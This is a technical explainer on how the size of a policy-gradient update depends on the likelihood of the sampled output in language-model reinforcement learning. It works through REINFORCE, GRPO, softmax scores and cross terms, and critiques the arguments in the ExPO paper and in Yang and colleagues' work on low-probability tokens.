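# How the size of a policy-gradient update depends on the likelihood of the sampled output

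## What a policy-gradient update is and where likelihood enters it

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model answers a prompt, and a program or a second model gives the answer a numerical score, called the reward. The training procedure then changes the first model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the answer more likely if its reward was high and less likely if it was low. Policy-gradient methods choose this change by following the slope of the average reward. Developers use them late in a model's training to align it with human preferences or to improve its reasoning in fields such as mathematics and programming.

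A model might give one answer nine times out of ten and another once in a thousand tries. Researchers disagree about whether it learns more from likely or unlikely answers, and several have based training methods on their view. A few lines of calculus are enough to understand the disagreement.

### The policy and its expected reward

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text that may be a word, part of a word or a single character. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the prompt x and the tokens written so far. It randomly samples the next token from those probabilities, and repeats the process until it samples an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit. The complete answer is the output, y. The model can therefore be treated as a policy, π(y|x), which is a probability distribution over all the outputs that could follow the prompt.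 The likelihood of an output is the probability that the current policy assigns to it.

That probability is the product of the token probabilities, each one conditional on what came before:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. An answer of five hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a likelihood of about 10⁻²³. The policy would almost never write that exact answer again, even though each token in it was likely given the tokens before it.

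The reward of an output y is r(y). The expected reward J is the average reward of outputs sampled from the policy, which is the sum of π(y|x) r(y) over all outputs. Training also averages over many prompts, but one prompt is enough for the derivations. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, J is the probability that the model answers correctly.

### From the expected reward to an update

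To raise J, a training procedure needs its gradient, ∇J: the list of slopes, one per parameter, that together point in the direction of steepest increase. The parameters affect J only through the probabilities, so ∇J is the sum over all outputs of r(y) ∇π(y|x). Nobody can compute that sum, because the number of possible outputs is astronomical. The way out is a standard fact about logarithms. The derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u, so ∇log π(y|x) = ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x), and therefore

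∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x).

This is the likelihood-ratio identity. Putting it into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y|x) r(y) s(y), with s(y) = ∇log π(y|x).

Statisticians call s(y) the score; it is a direction in parameter space, not a grade. The identity weights each term by the output's probability π(y|x), so the sum is an average, which can be estimated by sampling. An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the score of an output is the sum of the scores of its tokens.

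Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, made a learning rule of this and named it REINFORCE. Sample one output, observe its reward, and change the parameters θ by

Δθ = η · w · s(y),

where η is the learning rate, a small positive number, and w is the sample weight. In REINFORCE w is the reward minus a baseline b. Williams proved that the average of these updates is η times ∇J. The guarantee covers only the average: a single update from a single sample may point well away from the gradient.

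Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change this result. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Weaver and Tao, 2013) gives a short proof. The baseline adds −b s(y) to each sample, and the average of s(y) is Σ π(y|x) s(y), which equals Σ ∇π(y|x) by the likelihood-ratio identity. This is the gradient of Σ π(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The proof requires that b not depend on the sampled output and that the outputs come from the policy itself. The baseline does change the variance of individual updates, and a good baseline reduces it. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, A, which is positive for an output that did better than the baseline and negative for one that did worse.

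*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and obtains a reward for each. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the answer is assigned that advantage. For example, if two of eight answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

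Strictly, a group mean breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the sampled output, because the mean includes each answer's own reward. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that this is harmless for the plain group mean, without the division by the standard deviation. For a group of G answers, the update is (G−1)/G times the update with a baseline computed from the other answers only, and a larger learning rate can offset this factor.

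All of this assumes on-policy training, in which the outputs come from the policy being updated. Outputs from another source, such as an older version of the model or a human expert, are off-policy, and their average update no longer equals η∇J. The usual remedy is the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. Multiplying an update by the product of these ratios over the whole output restores the correct average, provided the source could have produced every output that the current policy can. Small differences in probability compound in this product, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of five hundred tokens gives about 145. Han and Hu point out that such differences arise even when the parameters are identical, because developers often generate answers with one piece of software and compute gradients with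 another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

### The score of a softmax

How long the vector s(y) is, and how its length varies with likelihood, depends on how the model produces its probabilities. A language model's last layer computes one number per vocabulary entry, the logit z, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zₘ).

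Taking the logarithm gives log pₖ = zₖ − log Σ exp(zₘ). When we differentiate with respect to a logit zₙ, the first term contributes 1 if n is the sampled token k and 0 otherwise. The second contributes −exp(zₙ) / Σ exp(zₘ), which is −pₙ. The score with respect to the logits is therefore a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 for the sampled token and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of probabilities.

Take a vocabulary of three words, "yes", "no" and "perhaps", with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

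| Sampled word | Probability | Score (entries for yes, no, perhaps) | Length of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.7 | (0.3, −0.2, −0.1) | 0.37 |
| no | 0.2 | (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) | 1.07 |
| perhaps | 0.1 | (−0.7, −0.2, 0.9) | 1.16 |

With a positive weight, each update raises the logit of the sampled word and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The last column gives the update's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The sum of the entries' absolute values has a simpler formula, 2(1 − p), where p is the probability of the sampled token, so it falls to zero as p approaches 1. *GAW-PO* (2026) uses this formula in a method for learning from preferred and rejected answers.

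To illustrate the baseline result with the same example, suppose that "no" is the right answer and earns 1, while the other words earn 0. Without a baseline, only draws of "no" produce an update, and the average update, leaving out η, is 0.2 times the score of "no", which is (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02). With the expected reward of 0.2 as the baseline, "no" gets a weight of 0.8 and the other words get −0.2. All three words now produce updates. The average update stays the same, but its variance, summed over the three entries, drops from 0.18 to 0.11.

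The expected reward is a convenient baseline but not always the best one. Weaver and Tao recount Dayan's 1990 result that, for a choice between two outputs, the variance is lowest when the baseline weights each output's reward by the probability of the *other* output. This gives more weight to the reward of the rarer output, which has the longer score.

These scores are taken with respect to the logits, but training changes the parameters that produce the logits. The parameter score is the logit score passed back through the network, which stretches it by different amounts in different directions. Dividing each token's contribution by 2(1 − p), as GAW-PO does, therefore gives tokens equal lengths at the logits but not necessarily in the parameters. The choice of parameters can matter a great deal. Williams worked out the case of a unit with two possible outputs. If the adjustable parameter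 is the probability p of one output, that output's score is 1/p, which grows without limit as the output gets rarer. If the parameter is a logit, the score is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1.

### Two places where likelihood enters

Likelihood first affects how often an output is sampled. In on-policy training, output y is sampled with probability π(y|x), which accounts for the factor π(y|x) in the formula for ∇J. REINFORCE does not multiply each sample's update by this factor, because sampling already weights outputs by their likelihood.

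The output's likelihood also affects the length of the score, and therefore how far one update moves the model for a given weight. In the single-token example in the table, one draw of "perhaps" moves the logits about three times as far as one draw of "yes". The dependence is less direct for a whole output because the score is a sum over many tokens, whose contributions may reinforce or cancel one another.

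An unlikely word produces a larger update each time it is drawn, but it is drawn less often. In a thousand draws at fixed probabilities, "yes" comes up about 700 times and "perhaps" about 100 times. If every draw has the same weight, the draws of "yes" add up to a movement of length 262 and those of "perhaps" to one of length 116, so in this example the rarer word has the smaller total effect. The draws of "no" add up to a movement of length 214, and the three movements cancel exactly, as the baseline proof showed.

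In off-policy training, the policy's likelihood of an output does not determine how often that output appears in the batch. For example, the batch can include an expert's solution that is very improbable under the policy. Unless the method applies importance ratios, likelihood then affects the update only through the score, which is the gradient of the output's log-probability.

### How much an update improves the policy

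A long step is not the same as a useful one. To judge usefulness, researchers approximate J near the current parameters by a straight line:

ΔJ ≈ ∇J · Δθ = η w ∇J · s(y).

The dot denotes the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. It is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The right-hand side is the first-order gain of the update.

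In the three-word example, with "no" still the only word that earns a reward, ∇J with respect to the logits is (−0.14, 0.16, −0.02). If the model samples "no" and w is 1, the first-order gain is 0.228η. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predicted rise in J is 0.0228, and the actual rise, found by recomputing the softmax, is 0.0237. At a learning rate of 1, the predicted rise is 0.228 and the actual rise is 0.304. Because J here is the probability of "no", this is the same expansion that *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses to work out how one update changes the probability of the sampled token.

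Schwab (2026) explains in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* that a positive first-order gain guarantees improvement if the learning rate is small enough. The possible error in this first-order calculation grows with the square of the step. If the gain is zero, whether the update improves J depends on the curvature of J. Schwab also cautions that an adaptive optimizer with momentum may not move the parameters along Δθ. This caveat applies to much of the practical work on language models, which often uses AdamW, an optimizer of this type.

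Two papers start from this same framework and seem to contradict each other. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines the first-order gain and concludes that a high-reward sample improves the model most when it is already likely under the current policy. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examines the gradients of individual tokens and concludes that unlikely tokens dominate the update. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) later measured the same pattern of unlikely tokens dominating.

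## The case that likely outputs improve the model most

Zhou and colleagues wanted to train models on mathematics problems that the models almost never solve. Usually every answer a model samples to such a problem is wrong, so GRPO gives all of them an advantage of zero, and a correct answer has to come from elsewhere. In the experiments, explanations that the model itself wrote after seeing the correct final answer mostly helped more than solutions written by human experts. The model assigns a much higher probability to its own explanations than to the experts' solutions, and Zhou and colleagues use the first-order gain to argue that this is why the explanations work better.

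### The own term and the cross terms

Their J averages over prompts as well as outputs, so each prompt x counts in proportion to its probability P(x) in the training data. The gradient ∇J is then the sum of P(x′) π(y′|x′) r(y′) s(y′) over every prompt x′ and every output y′. Leaving out the learning rate η, the first-order gain from training on a single output y, whether it came from the policy or from another source, is

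w Σ P(x′) π(y′|x′) r(y′) s(y) · s(y′).

In one term of this sum, y′ is the trained output y itself. The inner product of a vector with itself is its squared length, so this term is

own term = w · P(x) · π(y|x) · ‖s(y)‖² · r(y).

The remaining terms are the cross terms. By the likelihood-ratio identity, π(y|x) s(y) is the gradient of π(y|x), so the own term is the change in the trained output's probability, multiplied by that output's reward and by P(x). Each cross term is the change in another output's probability, multiplied by that other output's reward and by P(x).

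The own term contains the factor π(y|x). If two correct outputs have scores of equal length and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 under the policy, the own term of the first is twenty times as large. Zhou and colleagues argue that the own term dominates the sum, and conclude that a correct output improves the policy substantially only if it is already reasonably likely.

They call such an output in-distribution, which is a relative term. Of two outputs to the same prompt, the one with the higher probability under the current policy is more in-distribution. They set no fixed threshold, but they advise choosing training outputs whose probability is well above zero and not too far below that of the most likely output.

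### Why the cross terms might be small

The conclusion depends on neglecting the cross terms, which the paper defends mainly with a geometric argument. A score has one entry per parameter, so it has billions of entries even for a fairly small language model. Two unrelated vectors in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so their inner product is small compared with the product of their lengths. The paper makes an exception for prompts and solutions that closely resemble each other.

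Their Lemma 1 concerns a simplified policy, a softmax over a finite set of outputs, each with its own logit z. The gradients of the logits with respect to the parameters are perpendicular to each other and have the same squared length C. With C = 1 this is the independent-logit model, in which outputs affect each other only because probabilities sum to one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) studies this model as the "bandit case" of reinforcement learning and notes that even here J is not a concave function of the logits.

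The score of output j in this policy is ∇zⱼ minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Multiplying out the scores of two different outputs j and k gives four pieces. The product of the two logit gradients is zero, the products of each with the average are πⱼC and πₖC, and the average multiplied by itself is C times the sum of all squared probabilities. Hence

s(j) · s(k) = C (Σπ² − πⱼ − πₖ).

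According to the lemma, this quantity strictly decreases as πⱼ increases if and only if πⱼ is below ½. Zhou and colleagues infer that the cross terms become negligible for an unlikely output.

### What Lemma 1 implies

If the inner product falls as πⱼ rises, it must rise as πⱼ falls, so the statement introducing the lemma, that the inner products "decrease as the sample becomes less likely", has the direction backwards. More importantly, as πⱼ goes to zero, the inner product approaches C(Σπ² − πₖ), not zero. Suppose the other two outputs have probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4, so that Σπ² is about 0.52. An output with probability near zero then has an inner product of about −0.08C with the first and +0.12C with the second, although its own term does go to zero.

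The proof also contains a smaller error, which is that it differentiates with respect to πⱼ while holding the other probabilities fixed, although they must shrink as πⱼ grows for the total to remain 1. If they shrink in proportion, the turning point is not always ½ and can lie anywhere between about 0.40 and 0.75, depending on the other outputs. This does not change the limit for rare outputs.

The geometric argument runs into a more general difficulty. The proof that a baseline is harmless rests on the fact that, for any one prompt, the probability-weighted sum of all scores is zero. Taking the inner product of that sum with s(y) gives

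π(y|x) ‖s(y)‖² = − Σ π(y′|x) s(y) · s(y′),

where the sum runs over all the *other* outputs to the same prompt. This holds for any network, however many parameters it has. Before the rewards enter, then, the cross terms from a prompt add up to exactly minus the own term. Each may be tiny, but there are astronomically many of them. The intuition is that any probability one output gains, the others have to lose. If every output earned a reward of 1, J could not change at all, yet the own term would still be positive.

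The improvement therefore depends on which other outputs lose probability. It does no harm if wrong outputs lose it, but if other correct outputs do, the cross terms are negative and can outweigh the own term.

### The exact gain in the independent-logit model

The independent-logit model is simple enough to compute the whole first-order gain, cross terms included. Take one prompt, with the expected reward as the baseline, so that A = r − J. Raising the logit of output k by a small amount changes J by πₖAₖ times that amount, so ∇J is the vector with entries πₖAₖ. Taking its inner product with the score of the trained output y (the one-hot vector minus the probabilities) and multiplying by ηw gives

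first-order gain = η w [ π_y A_y − Σ π²A ],

where the sum runs over all outputs, including y.

Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. Two are correct, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.59, and one is wrong, with probability 0.40. Correct outputs earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so J is 0.60. If training updates on the rare correct output with w = 1, that output's own term is 0.01 × 1.4882 = +0.0149. The only cross term with a nonzero reward is that of the likely correct output, 0.59 × (0.5082 − 0.01 − 0.59) = −0.0542. The total is −0.0393, so to first order this update makes the model less likely to answer correctly, even though it reinforces a correct output.

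The effect also appears without the linear approximation. With a learning rate of 0.1, the approximation predicts that J falls by 0.00393, and recomputing the softmax gives a fall of 0.00388.

Comparing this update with one that Zhou and colleagues analyze in an appendix helps show where the loss comes from. They raise a single logit of a softmax policy and hold the others fixed. Every other output then loses the same fraction of its probability, and its loss is roughly the product of its own probability, the probability of the output whose logit rose, and the size of the rise. They take this as further evidence that training on likely outputs has larger effects. A policy-gradient update, however, also lowers the logits of all the other outputs, each in proportion to its probability. The table gives the changes in probability per unit of learning rate, to first order.

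| Output | Probability | Raising only the rare output's logit | Full policy-gradient update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, trained on | 0.01 | +0.0099 | +0.0149 |
| Correct | 0.59 | −0.0059 | −0.0542 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | −0.0040 | +0.0393 |
| Change in J | | +0.0040 | −0.0393 |

The full update changes the three logits by +0.99, −0.59 and −0.40. Lowering every logit by the same amount would leave the softmax unchanged, so an output loses probability only if its logit drops by more than the probability-weighted average drop, which is 0.498 here. The likely correct output's logit drops by 0.59, so it loses probability. Most of that probability goes to the wrong output, whose logit drops by only 0.40.

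*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for a whole batch of samples in the same kind of model, and the formula confirms the calculation. Its update follows the gradient of the probability instead of the log probability, which multiplies each sample's effect by its probability. For a batch containing only the rare correct output, with a reward of 1, the formula gives a change of −0.000393 per unit of learning rate, which is 0.01 times −0.0393. The paper divides the total differently, into a part due to sampled outputs, which is never negative, and a part due to outputs missing from the batch, which can be negative. Here the two parts are +0.00004 and −0.00043.

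Their analysis also indicates that the problem should arise mainly when batches are small. An output with probability p is missing from a batch of N independent samples with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For the likely correct output in the example, this is 0.41 with one sample and less than one in a million with sixteen. In ordinary on-policy training, the likely correct output will therefore almost always be in the batch, and the updates from sampling it will make up for the loss. Liu and colleagues simulated a policy over 128,000 tokens, of which 10,000 were correct, with batches of between 4 and 51,200 samples. Some correct tokens lost probability when batches were small, but all of them gained when batches were very large.

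If w is the advantage, on-policy updates in the three-output example raise J by 0.113 on average. The rare correct output lowers J by 0.0157 each time it is drawn, but it accounts for only one draw in a hundred. This decrease therefore matters most for methods that insert a rare correct output from outside or multiply its weight.

### What survives

If the prompt has only one correct output and wrong outputs earn exactly 0, every cross term from that prompt has a reward of 0 and vanishes. The own term is then the exact first-order gain for that prompt. This holds for any network, not only the independent-logit model. Cross terms from other prompts can remain, because training on one problem may change the answers to another.

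The division into own and cross terms depends on the condition that wrong outputs earn 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward, so that correct outputs earn 0 and wrong ones −1, leaves ∇J unchanged. But the own term of a correct output is then zero, and the entire gain comes from the cross terms. Since the choice of zero on the reward scale is arbitrary, the size of the own term alone cannot measure how useful an output is. The exact formula avoids this problem by using advantages.

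A more general version of the claim does hold up in the independent-logit model. Compare two correct outputs to the same prompt, y and y′, trained on with the same weight. The sum Σπ²A is the same for both, so their gains differ by

η w (1 − J) (π_y − π_y′).

The more likely output always has the larger gain. In the three-output example, training on the likely correct output yields a gain of +0.193 per unit of learning rate, compared with −0.039 for the rare one. Zhou and colleagues' comparative definition of in-distribution therefore ranks equally rewarded outputs correctly in this model, even though their derivation wrongly omits some terms. This result compares outputs under one fixed policy. It does not establish how an output's gain changes as the policy makes that output more or less likely, partly because the norm of the score shrinks as the output's probability approaches 1.

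The own term can still be a poor measure of how much more the likelier output improves the model, especially on the hard problems that motivated the argument. Suppose a prompt has two correct outputs, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.019, and one wrong output with probability 0.98. Judged by the own terms alone, training on the likelier correct output gives about 19 times the gain of training on the rarer one. Under the exact formula, it gives only 1.9 times the gain (0.0375 against 0.0198). Training on the rarer output mainly lowers the probability of the wrong answer, and about nine-tenths of the resulting gain is the cross term, the probability this frees for the other correct output.

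If the probability of a wrong answer is instead spread over a very large number of outputs, the update has no dominant wrong answer to push down. The gains are then 0.0183 and 0.0006, a ratio of about 29. So even among policies that succeed 2% of the time, how much more the model gains from the likelier output depends heavily on how the probability of a wrong answer is spread.

The same example suggests that reinforcing a correct output is unlikely to do much harm on hard problems. With rewards of 1 and 0, the gain from a correct output can be negative only if its probability is below the sum of the squared probabilities of all correct outputs. That sum cannot exceed J², so at J = 0.02 the output would need a probability below 0.0004, and the probability of wrong answers would also have to be sufficiently spread out. The loss can be large only if the update suppresses a correct output that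 has high probability, and the model has no such output on a hard problem.

The theory of the independent-logit model gives some further support to the idea that low probability slows learning. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that gradient ascent reaches the best policy, and the proof requires the gradient to stay large while the policy is far from optimal. The proof's lower bound on the gradient is nearly useless when the best output has a very low probability, because each output's entry in ∇J has that output's probability as a factor.

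Under repeated on-policy training, this factor also widens the gap between likely and rare correct outputs. The average update raises the logit of output k by ηπₖAₖ. In the example with J = 0.60, that is 0.236η for the likely correct output and 0.004η for the rare one, although both earn the same reward. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) applies this model to groups of similar solutions in RLVR, which is reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers. If one correct group starts out strictly more likely than every other, it ends up with all the probability in the limit of many tiny average updates. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) reports the same outcome from a simulation of GRPO with three correct outputs, where the policy concentrated on the one that was initially most likely. Likely outputs can therefore produce a larger gain in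 J while variety among the correct outputs falls.

### Cross terms in real networks

A language model's answers share parameters, so the model does not have an independent logit for each complete answer. Answers to the same question also often share much of their text, which is the exception that Zhou and colleagues allowed for.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, studied the inner product between the scores of a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. (Liu Leqi co-wrote both this paper and *ExPO*.) For a single token and the parameters of the last layer, the assumptions of Lemma 1 hold exactly. If the model samples from M equally likely tokens, the inner product of any two of their scores is −C/M. Yuan and colleagues derived the same value separately, with C equal to the squared length of the last layer's input vector.

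The sign can change when the answers are longer. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the cosine between their scores soon became negative and stayed negative. When both answers continued with the same words after the label, the cosine was positive, and it was larger for the longer of two continuations. The scores of the two label tokens pointed in opposing directions, but the scores of some identical tokens were almost parallel.

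This is evidence against neglecting cross terms, but it is also a reason not to apply the negative example to language models without further evidence. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem probably share many steps and phrases, so training on the rare one may raise the probability of the likely one, whereas the independent-logit model predicts a fall. Yuan and colleagues' experiment paired a correct answer with an incorrect one, so it does not measure this effect directly.

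Effects across prompts have been harder to determine. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) start from the same expansion, in which an update on one answer changes the log-probability of another by the learning rate times the advantage times the inner product of the two scores. Computing these inner products for a large model takes a lot of computation, so they tracked the changes in log-probability instead. They trained models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before training, they sampled four answers per problem from the original model, and during training they measured how each update changed the probability of those answers.

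The changes grew larger during training, and the correct answers being tracked became less likely. Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as negative interference, in which learning to solve some problems makes the model worse at others. The result does show that updates substantially affect outputs outside the batch. But the study tracked particular answers in the original model's wording. A model that learns to express its solutions differently will assign less probability to its old ones even on problems it still solves, and average accuracy rose during training. It is therefore unclear how much of the decline was a lower probability of answering correctly and how much was a change of style.

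## The case that unlikely tokens dominate the update

Yang and colleagues (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) studied how far each token in an answer moves the parameters, whereas Zhou and colleagues studied how much reward a model gains by training on a complete answer. A low-probability token moves the parameters much further than a token with a probability close to 1. Each update sums the gradients of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and Yang and colleagues argue that the unlikely tokens outweigh the others and that reducing their influence improves training.

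### The length of a token's score

Let π be the probability of the sampled token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The score at the logits is the one-hot vector minus the probabilities of the N tokens in the vocabulary, so its squared length is

‖s‖² = (1 − π)² + Σ pₙ²,

where the sum runs over the other tokens. Their probabilities add up to 1 − π, which leaves the sum little freedom. It reaches its maximum, (1 − π)², when one other token has all the remaining probability. It reaches its minimum, (1 − π)²/(N − 1), when all N − 1 of them share it equally. Taking square roots gives

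√(N/(N−1)) · (1 − π) ≤ ‖s‖ ≤ √2 · (1 − π).

In the three-word example, "yes" has a probability of 0.7, so the length of its score must be between 0.367 and 0.424, and it is 0.374. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the factor in the lower bound is practically 1, so the length always lies between 1 − π and about 1.41(1 − π).

A token with probability 0.1 then has a score between 64 and 127 times as long as that of a token with probability 0.99. Among unlikely tokens, though, length barely depends on probability. The score is hardly longer at probability 0.001 than at 0.1, because 1 − π only rises from 0.9 to 0.999. The imbalance arises mostly because near-certain tokens contribute almost nothing.

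Unlikely tokens can contribute more to the update even when likely tokens far outnumber them, although enough likely tokens can make up for their shorter scores. Suppose a batch has 80,000 tokens with probability 0.99 and 10,000 with probability 0.1, and take 1 − π as the length of each score. If all the scores in a group pointed the same way, their sum would have length 800 for the likely tokens and 9,000 for the unlikely ones. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the lengths would grow only with the square root of the number of tokens, to about 3 and 90.

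Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How to Allocate, How to Learn?*, average the squared length over all the tokens that the policy might sample at one position. They write it as 1 − 2π + Σp², where the sum now includes the sampled token. The average of π is Σp², so the expected squared length is 1 − Σp². The quantity Σp² is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. For "yes", "no" and "perhaps" it is 0.54, so the expected squared length is 0.46. "No" and "perhaps" account for 79% of this average but only 30% of the draws.

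This result connects the size of an update to entropy, H = −Σ p log p, the usual measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log p is at most the logarithm of the average p. In symbols, −H ≤ log Σp², and therefore

expected squared length = 1 − Σp² ≤ 1 − e^(−H).

The average update must be small at a position where the entropy is close to zero, but it can also be small where the entropy is higher. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.9 and ten thousand others share the rest equally, the update's expected squared length is 0.19, although the upper bound implied by the entropy is 0.71.

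### From the logits to the rest of the network

To extend their bounds beyond the logits, Yang and colleagues treat the network as a chain of L layers. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients, starts from the gradient at the logits and multiplies it by the transposed Jacobian of one layer after another. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Their Proposition 4.2 assumes that the Jacobian of each layer ℓ has singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions) between two positive constants, c_ℓ and d_ℓ. The gradient δ_ℓ at the output of layer ℓ then satisfies

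c_(ℓ+1) ⋯ c_L · |w| · √(N/(N−1)) · (1 − π) ≤ ‖δ_ℓ‖ ≤ d_(ℓ+1) ⋯ d_L · |w| · √2 · (1 − π).

The weight w is close to the advantage in most cases. Yang and colleagues call the assumption unrestrictive, but the constants multiply from layer to layer. If every layer stretched vectors by between 0.9 and 1.1, the upper bound after 28 layers would be about 390 times the lower one. In that case, the proposition alone could not prove that a token with probability 0.1 has a larger gradient than one with probability 0.99.

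The lower bound has a more basic problem at the output layer. This layer maps a few thousand numbers to perhaps 100,000 logits, one per token, so its transposed Jacobian must send some nonzero vectors to zero. Suppose two tokens have identical output weights and a probability of 0.5 each. Sampling one of them gives a score of length 0.71 at the logits, but one layer down their contributions cancel and the gradient is exactly zero. The upper bound is unaffected, so near-certain tokens still have short gradients if the d's are moderate, but the proof does not guarantee long gradients for unlikely tokens.

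*Sharpness-Controlled Group Relative Policy Optimization with Token-Level Probability Shaping* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2025) extends the bounds from the layers' outputs to the parameters. Its lower bound relies on the same faulty step.

Measurements support the claim that unlikely tokens dominate the update better than the proof does. In a 7-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues found that the norm of the gradient over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* reports much larger gradients for unlikely tokens than for likely ones in a model of the same size when training is close to on-policy. The pattern reverses when training is far off-policy.

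### Separate updates on likely and unlikely tokens

A large gradient matters to other tokens only if it changes their probabilities. Yang and colleagues tested this while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M with GRPO on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. They sorted the sampled tokens into four groups by probability, with boundaries at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. After a single gradient step, they recorded how the probability of every token had changed. They then repeated the step using only the tokens below 0.25, and again using only those above 0.75, and averaged the results over ten random batches.

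Updating on unlikely tokens alone produced nearly the same changes as the full update, while updating on likely tokens alone produced a very different pattern. Likely tokens' probabilities even changed more when the update used only unlikely tokens than when it used only likely ones. This effect again comes from cross terms, this time between tokens. All tokens share the same parameters, and a likely token's own gradient is so small that other tokens' gradients affect its probability more.

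Yang and colleagues also counted how often the full update moved tokens in the intended direction. Tokens with a positive advantage should become more likely, but the share that did fell as token probability rose, and was slightly under half for those with a probability above 0.75. Random changes to the logits would give a similar figure, because they would raise and lower a token's log-probability about equally often. They would lower it slightly more often because log-probability is a concave function of the logits.

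Some of these apparent errors may be harmless. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within each group. If all eight answers to a puzzle begin with the same word, the updates to that word cancel, as they should, because the word does not separate good answers from bad ones. Yet the word's appearances in the better answers still count as positive tokens whose probability should have risen. Likely tokens recur across answers most often, so the count probably overstates the damage. The test also used plain gradient steps, whereas the training runs used AdamW, which rescales each parameter's entry in the summed gradient.

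The bounds and this experiment show how far a token moves the model, but they don't measure reward, so they can't show whether the move helps. To find out whether the dominance of unlikely tokens does harm, Yang and colleagues had to reduce it and compare the accuracy of the trained models.

### Two ways to restrain unlikely tokens

Their simpler method, Advantage Reweighting, multiplies each token's advantage by a factor that rises with its probability:

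A_new = [α π + (1 − α)] · A_old.

For the puzzles, α is 0.3, so a token with probability near 1 keeps its full advantage and one with probability near 0 keeps 70% of it. The correction is mild. Measured by 1 − π, a token with probability 0.1 normally has 90 times the influence of one with probability 0.99, and reweighting lowers this to 66 times.

The weight now depends on the sampled token, so the average update no longer equals η∇J, but the bias can be small. In the three-word example with "no" as the right answer and the expected reward as the baseline, reweighting shortens the average update by about a fifth and barely changes its direction.

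The other method, Low-Probability Token Isolation or Lopti, splits the tokens in each batch at a probability of 0.5. It updates the model on the unlikely tokens first and then on the likely ones. If the first update wrongly lowers the probability of a likely token in a good answer, 1 − π increases for that token, so its gradient is larger in the second update and its probability can recover. When the order was reversed, the model did significantly worse than under plain GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. The extra update lengthens a training step for a 3-billion-parameter model from 45 to 66 seconds.

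On the puzzles, Yang and colleagues report that, relative to plain GRPO, reweighting improved the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the combination by 46.2%. Le and colleagues give the model's accuracy with plain GRPO as 39%, so these improvements correspond to accuracies of about 53%, 54% and 57%. The model solved 6% of the puzzles before any training.

The advantage over plain GRPO was minimal on puzzles with few inhabitants and grew with the number of inhabitants. The methods also improved REINFORCE++, a related algorithm that does not compare answers within a group, raising accuracy from 23% to 34% with reweighting, 29% with Lopti and 41% with both. But Yang and colleagues used the same random seed in every experiment, so the results don't show how much accuracy varies from run to run. Values of α or of Lopti's threshold outside a fairly narrow range could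 also make the model perform worse than plain GRPO did.

The gains in mathematics were much smaller. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of problems and averaged six measures of accuracy. On the smaller set, reweighting raised the average from 38.98% to 40.01%. All of this gain came from one measure, the share of problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The average of the other five fell slightly, from 41.0% to 40.9%. On the larger set, reweighting raised the six-measure average from 39.83% to 41.09%, and most of that gain remains without the examination measure.

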